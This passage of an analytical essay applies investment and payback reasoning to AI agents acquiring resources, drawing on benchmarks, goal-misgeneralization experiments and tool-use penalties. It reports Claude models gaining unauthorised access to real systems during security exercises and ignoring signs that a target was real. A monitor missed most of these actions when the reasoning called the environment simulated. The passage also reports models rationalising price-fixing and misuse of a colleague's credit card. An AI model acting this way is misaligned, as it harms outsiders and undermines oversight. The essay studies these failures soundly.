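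They then used reinforcement learning on another open model, Qwen3.8-27B. Each exercise restored the business to its exact state on a morning between days 60 and 85 of an earlier run. The model then played the rest of the quarter four times, and each attempt earned a reward only if it made more profit than the original run. In half of the 16 groups of four attempts, every attempt had the same result, so the model learned nothing from them.

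The test used a business that the model had not trained on, with 12 quarters before training and 12 after. Both times, the same prompt told the agent to cover all customers from the first day. After training, the agent followed that instruction more steadily. It switched cover off an average of 1.0 times per quarter, down from 5.8, and had one quarter with a loss of more than $10,000 instead of three. It showed that it understood the effects of shortages in roughly 85% of cases, about as often as before. Training therefore changed the agent's actions much more than its understanding, and the stronger models' weakness had also been in their actions.

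The financial benefit is less certain. The average loss fell by $1,489, from $5,984 to $4,495, with a standard error of $1,133, so the true effect could be zero. The agent also kept paying for cover in quarters when customers didn't react to shortages, which is consistent with habit.

The training exercises lasted at most 30 days and always covered the end of a quarter, so they did not reward stocking up in the first 60 days. The trained agent still did that badly. It held 0.89 days of stock on average, although suppliers took 1.32 days to deliver, and spent $11,868 per quarter on emergency local purchases, compared with Astra's $4,190. Almost 90% of that spending occurred when cheaper supplies had been available on credit. Bansal and colleagues suspect that a rule in the prompt limiting how much stock the agent should hold also contributed. They propose starting some exercises earlier in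 the quarter, which would show whether the short exercises caused the problem.

### Tools that agents write for themselves

A program that an agent writes during a task is the closest match to the file agent's script. The start-up agents in CEO-Bench could write as many programs as they liked. Opus 4.8 wrote one to estimate which customers would cancel, and Fable 5 wrote one to forecast cash for its final weeks. Both programs contain figures for particular days or weeks, so each agent would have to edit its program before reusing it. Chen and colleagues take the programs as signs of sophisticated planning, but that interpretation doesn't show whether writing them was worth the effort.

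Answering that requires counting how often the agent later used each program and how much work it saved. As noted earlier, Qwen3.6-Plus used about 2.6 times as many tokens on EvoClawBench to write a skill and use it once as to do the task directly. That ratio gives an idea of how many uses a tool might need. If using the skill takes half as many tokens as the direct method, the agent has saved tokens overall by the fifth use. If the skill saves only a tenth, the agent breaks even on the seventeenth. Chen and colleagues have published their agents' full runs, so a researcher could make the same count for CEO-Bench. Until someone does, we can't tell from these runs whether agents write too many tools or too few.

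### Investing because the task asks for it

All of these agents invested to meet a goal that rewards investment. The prompt in AI-Work told its agents to maximise total earnings, and the other tests scored agents on money or the success of a business, so buying stock or capacity was part of the job. None of the five tests measures the unprompted acquisition of resources that worried Omohundro and Bostrom.

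Underinvestment in a simulated business is also weak evidence that an agent will show restraint elsewhere. An agent that buys too few vegetables for a wholesale business must spend cash on each extra crate, whereas an agent working on a computer may find a password in a file and need only one step to use it. The payback time for using the password is so short that even an agent that plans badly could find it worthwhile.

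An observer can also misread large holdings. Opus 4.8 had a note in its notebook to spend its 2.1 billion credits, but someone who saw only the club's accounts might think it was hoarding them. The agent may have kept putting off a decision that felt risky.

To test unprompted acquisition, a researcher would give the agent an ordinary task with no mention of profit and leave extra access or computing power within reach. The researcher would vary how much the agent must spend to get the extra resource, how long the task lasts and whether the resource helps. An agent that follows payback reasoning would take the resource only when it could recover that spending before the task ends. If it took the resource just as often when it was useless, it would be behaving more like the agent that kept collecting keys after it had run out of boxes to open.

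## Where the comparison with investment breaks down

### Acquisitions that outlive their use

The key-collecting agent comes from an experiment in which the value of each key is easy to work out. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) adapted a video game in which an agent moves through mazes containing keys and chests. The agent picks up keys by walking over them, uses up one key to open each chest, and earns reward only for opening chests. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested it on mazes with twice as many keys as chests.

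Half the keys in the test were therefore useless. Fetching a surplus key takes steps and brings no reward, so payback reasoning predicts that the agent will leave it alone. Instead, the agent went out of its way to gather all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show what the agent is already carrying. Langosco and colleagues reported the agent's returns but didn't count the surplus keys it picked up, so the strength of the habit is hard to judge.

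The agent kept acting on an outdated shadow price, which is the economists' term for the value of one more unit of something scarce. Another key is worth one more opened chest when there are 3 keys and 10 chests, but nothing when there are 10 keys and 3 chests. Langosco and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.999, so a 50-step detour with three chests still to open reduces their discounted value by only about 5%, or 0.15 of a chest. An agent that still values a key at one chest will make that detour every time.

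*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) rebuilt the task with those numbers of keys and chests and tested what share of the training mazes must have surplus keys before the habit of over-collecting disappears. The share was about 10% with ordinary training, which draws mazes at random from a fixed mixture. A smaller share has little effect because the habit then barely lowers the average return. If over-collecting loses 30% of the return in 1% of mazes, the average falls by only about 0.3%, and training that stops slightly short of the best policy may never correct it.

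The researchers also tried choosing training mazes by regret, the gap between the agent's return and the best possible return in the same maze. Mazes where the agent wastes time on keys have high regret, so they come up more often in training. When they calculated the best possible return exactly, the more flexible of their two methods worked well even if only one maze in 100,000 had surplus keys. When they estimated it from the best return the agent had ever achieved, the same method did worse than ordinary training. The agent had rarely done well in mazes with few chests, so its estimated regret in those mazes was low.

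A longer episode can make an acquisition useless in the same way. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), agents earn a point for each apple, lose a point when a monster hits them and can collect shields for protection. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so shields are useful. In longer episodes, an agent trained only on 25-step episodes often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples. The football managers that were still building facilities near the end of the game may have had a similar habit.

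Thorstad answered the keys example by saying that any current language model can explain why hoarding keys is a mistake. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested how one such model acts. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a small OpenAI model, mazes written as text. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key. When they removed the door, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were toward the key.

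In another maze, the key was on one of two equally short paths, and the model picked it up in 67% of runs. This is consistent with payback reasoning, because picking up a useless key loses nothing if it takes no extra steps. The much lower rate in the other maze suggests that the length of the detour had some effect on the model's choice, though the mazes also differed in difficulty. The prompt explained what keys and doors do, which may have implied that the key mattered. So a language model can show a weak form of the habit, but this model is small and the effect is much weaker than the one Langosco and colleagues saw.

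An observer can often correct the prediction by using the value an acquisition had during training instead of its value in the current task, but this requires knowing what the training tasks were like. Training on human choices adds another difficulty, because people value many things only as means. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may only want to be healthy. The paper shows that in some environments, an agent that mistakes such means for ends produces highly undesirable outcomes.

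### Costs that fall on someone else

A firm pays for the machines it buys, but the user often pays for the tools an agent calls. The result of each call also stays in the text that the model processes at every later step, which makes the rest of the run slower and more expensive. If the reward doesn't reflect this expense and delay, payback reasoning predicts that the agent will call any tool with even a slight chance of helping.

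In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) found a lot of such waste in 221 attempts by two Qwen3.5 models at GAIA, a set of questions that take many steps and several kinds of tool to answer. Using another model as a judge, they classed 68% of the tool calls as removable without breaking the chain of evidence behind the answer.

The obvious fix is to penalize the agent for each call. Jayarao, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Translate-R1* with Qwen3-4B, a small model that could call a much larger model to translate text up to twice per question. When there was no penalty, training raised the small model's use of translation on maths questions in widely used languages from 0.7% to 87.7% of the maximum, without improving its score. On multiple-choice questions in less widely used languages, translation without a penalty raised the score from 49.3% to 76.0%.

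The researchers then subtracted 0.1 points for each call. The model almost stopped translating, and its score on the multiple-choice questions in less widely used languages was 48.7%, slightly below where it had started. Under the break-even rule, the model should have kept translating, because when there was no penalty it made about 1.3 calls per question and gained about 0.27 points, more than the 0.13 points the penalty would have taken away. Payback reasoning identifies the better policy here, but it doesn't predict what training produced. Penalties of other sizes led to much the same result.

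A likely reason is that a penalty for using a tool raises the competent-use threshold. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) similarly warns that strong penalties early in training may teach agents to avoid tools altogether. Jayarao and colleagues add that when the model happens to answer correctly without translating, the penalty makes translation look wasteful even where the model usually needs it.

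They therefore penalized translation only on questions that the model had repeatedly answered correctly without help. Under this rule, the model scored 74.5% on the multiple-choice questions, close to its result when it could translate without a penalty. On maths in widely used languages, it made only 26.8% of the maximum number of calls.

Ye and colleagues instead adjusted the charge to the difficulty of each task. Before training, a judge model estimated a budget of calls for each task from a successful attempt. A correct answer then earned

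1 + 0.5 × tanh(k(1 − u)),

where u is the number of budgets the attempt used and k sets how steep the charge is. The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1, so a correct answer always earns between 0.5 and 1.5 points. A wrong answer always earns less than 0.5, so the agent can't gain by giving up accuracy to save calls. With k equal to 1, one call over budget lowers the reward by about 0.16 if the budget is three calls, but only 0.05 if it is ten. The measure u also counts repeated calls twice and adds a charge for evidence the agent never found.

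With the heavier of two penalties for making calls, the largest model's success rate on GAIA rose from 51.3% to 57.4%, and it made about half as many calls. A mid-sized model kept roughly the same success rate with 59% fewer calls. But on four sets of simpler questions, the mid-sized model also stopped making useful calls, and its scores fell. An alternative method, which compares each attempt with the shortest correct attempt in its group, eventually reduced the largest model to 0.01 calls per attempt.

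Developers can penalize an agent for effects it would otherwise ignore, but they have to set the penalty carefully and be able to measure what they are penalizing. Tool calls are easy to count, but weakened security and losses to strangers whose systems the agent enters are much harder to measure.

### Investment or recklessness

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model's task was to break into a fictional target. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open.

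One run by Claude Mythos 5 superficially resembled a large capital investment, but most of the losses from the model's actions would have fallen on outsiders. Those losses were therefore missing from the agent's account, as users' bills for tool calls are. The model settled on a plan within about 70 actions, took more than 1,300 further actions to get what the plan required, and carried out the main step at around action 1,400. It was still working on the exercise when the session timed out at action 1,881.

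Other evidence fits the comparison with investment poorly. Anthropic's researchers replayed the run from points near the harmful actions and inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, 55% of the time after one further turn, and 40% of the time after three. The plan's expected benefits and drawbacks hardly change in three turns, so an agent weighing them should stop about as often in each case.

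Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and suspects that the model continued mainly because it had already started. An investor can have a good reason to finish a half-built project, since only the remaining costs matter, but that doesn't explain why the same reminder became so much less effective within three turns.

Evidence that it might cause harm also had little effect on the model's actions. At one decision point, the researchers added signs that the system was real. The model then said that the system might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but it took actions outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. An agent that gave substantial weight to outsiders' losses should have taken those actions less often.

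Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify what it is already doing. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercises, and there is no sign that the models sought access for later use. Its account therefore fits reckless task pursuit much better than investment. However, Anthropic was assessing its own models, and METR, an outside evaluator, has agreed to investigate independently. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

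Penalizing an agent for this kind of harm requires detecting it. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 50% of Mythos 5's actions when it could not see the model's reasoning, but only about 1% when it could, because the reasoning repeatedly described the environment as simulated. A training penalty based on the monitor with access to the reasoning would have missed nearly all the harmful actions, and might have taught the model to write more persuasive excuses.

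### Assets that survive the episode

The earlier deadlines for buying are based on the assumption that assets disappear at the end of the episode, as they usually do in training. In deployment, a script may stay in a shared folder and notes in a memory file, and a login may work until someone revokes it.

Suppose the file agent works in 30-step sessions. Writing its tool loses 10 files in the first session. If the tool survives, the agent processes 60 files instead of 30 in each later session and more than makes up the loss in the second. If the tool has a probability s of surviving from each session to the next, the expected later gain is

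30(s + s² + s³ + …) = 30s/(1 − s).

This exceeds the 10 files lost in the first session if s is greater than one quarter.

An observer can't tell from the calculation whether the agent will care about those later files. Training on separate sessions gives the agent no reason to, but training on linked tasks or a user's request for reusable work might.

Ownership of an asset can also be unclear. A firm has one set of accounts, but the same trained model may run in thousands of separate sessions at once. A login an agent obtains in one session may help another user's session or a different company's model. The session that spends steps getting the login may receive none of the benefit. An agent that finds a leftover login can benefit almost immediately because another agent has already done the work of getting it.

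An agent may not even keep what it learns within a single session. When a run becomes too long for the model to process at once, software replaces earlier text with a summary. Anthropic tested how this affected Mythos 5 by asking it at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this possibility fell to nearly zero after the first summary and jumped to about 40% after the second. An agent's investment in information may therefore lose or regain its value depending on what a summary includes.

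The model can cover these cases if the observer specifies whose gains count and how likely each asset is to survive. Developers can change that likelihood directly. If every login expires at the end of a session, an agent has no reason to seek one that would take longer than that to make up for the effort of getting it. But if logins persist in deployment, a test that deletes everything between runs may miss resources that an agent would acquire there.

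### Agents that can't borrow

Under standard investment theory, an observer can often judge a project without knowing the investor's preferences. Suppose a project costs $100 today and returns $120 next year, and anyone can borrow or lend at 10%. The return is worth about $109 today. A patient owner can pay the $100 and wait. An impatient owner can borrow $109 against next year's return, pay the $100 and spend the remaining $9 now. Both should accept the project.

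Economists call this result Fisher separation, after Irving Fisher. The decision to invest depends on the market interest rate, while the owner's preferences affect only how much they then borrow or lend.

An agent usually has nobody to borrow from. The earlier 20-point purchase, which yields 1 point per step forever, is worthwhile for an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 but not for one with 0.95. If the second agent could borrow at about 1% per step, the interest rate that matches a discount factor of 0.99, it could borrow 99 points against the future gains, spend 20 on the purchase and have 79 left immediately. Both agents should then make the purchase. Without a lender, the choice depends on each agent's own discount factor.

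The lack of credit matters even to an agent that doesn't discount. Suppose an agent has 30 points and fails its task unless it has at least 25 after ten steps. If it makes the 20-point purchase, it will have only 20 points by then, however much the purchase would earn later. A firm in that position could take out a short-term loan. Steps are even harder to borrow than points, because an agent with 30 steps left can't use 10 of tomorrow's steps today.

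Resale would help for a similar reason. An agent that could sell its asset for at least 5 points after ten steps would meet the 25-point requirement and could safely buy.

An observer can fix this by using the agent's own discount factor and treating its budget and pass mark as constraints. The calculation is then harder, because the observer can no longer apply one hurdle rate to every agent.

Some agents do have credit, including the simulated wholesaler, which could buy supplies before paying for them. A company could also let its agents trade computing time at a common price. Impatient agents would then invest more like patient ones, and agents with small budgets could make larger purchases. A developer who relies on tight budgets to limit what agents acquire should check whether those agents can lend each other unused allowances.

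### Refusals and prices

Payback reasoning treats every obstacle as a cost that a large enough gain will always outweigh. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank appears to work differently. He is unwilling to abandon his scruples even for a great gain, and he doesn't weigh the money in the vault against a cost of breaking the law.

The difference matters more as agents become more patient. In the earlier example of an agent trying a login it had found, the penalty needed to deter the more patient agent was sixteen times as large. An agent that excludes unauthorised logins from its options will refuse them however patient it is.

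Some of Anthropic's evidence suggests that models follow a rule of this kind. When a replay included an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never continued by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. Finishing the exercise was worth just as much in these replays, so a smaller potential gain doesn't explain the change. But models that weighed gains against harms could behave the same way if they gave very heavy weight to harm they were certain would occur, so the replays don't prove that the models were following a rule.

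A defender of the investment model can reply that an agent will abandon some refusals if the gain is large enough. Thorstad concedes that he may bend his scruples "from time to time", and an AI agent could also give up a refusal it was trained to make. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5 rationalised price-fixing in a simulated business after describing the practice as unethical.

An agent can also fail to refuse when the gain isn't large. During training, Mythos 5 considered paying for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. It noted that this might be financial misuse, but went ahead on the grounds that it was in a sandbox, a closed test environment. It decided that the rule didn't matter there, without arguing that the ticket was valuable enough to justify the misuse.

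This suggests an alternative to adding a large penalty. An observer can remove forbidden acquisitions from the agent's options, apply payback reasoning to the rest, and estimate how often the agent will mistake a forbidden acquisition for a permitted one. If that happens independently in 1% of cases, an agent that encounters 100 forbidden opportunities has about a 63% chance of taking at least one. If the opportunities were identical, an agent that consistently weighed the penalty against the return would take all of them or none.

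Developers can train refusals directly. Anthropic built training tasks that a legitimate obstacle makes impossible, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It left early versions of these tasks out of the released Mythos 5's training, partly because employees found the model trained without them more usable, and now considers that a mistake. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower scores mean less biased reasoning, the released model averaged about 4.1, and a version trained on a broader set of alignment tasks averaged about 2.8.

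A researcher could test whether an agent refuses a forbidden login outright or would accept it for a large enough gain. The test would offer the same login with larger and larger gains, then keep the gain fixed and make the prohibition less and less clear. An agent that weighs the gain against the prohibition would accept once the gain was large enough. An agent with an imperfectly learned rule might refuse at every gain but start to accept as the prohibition became ambiguous.
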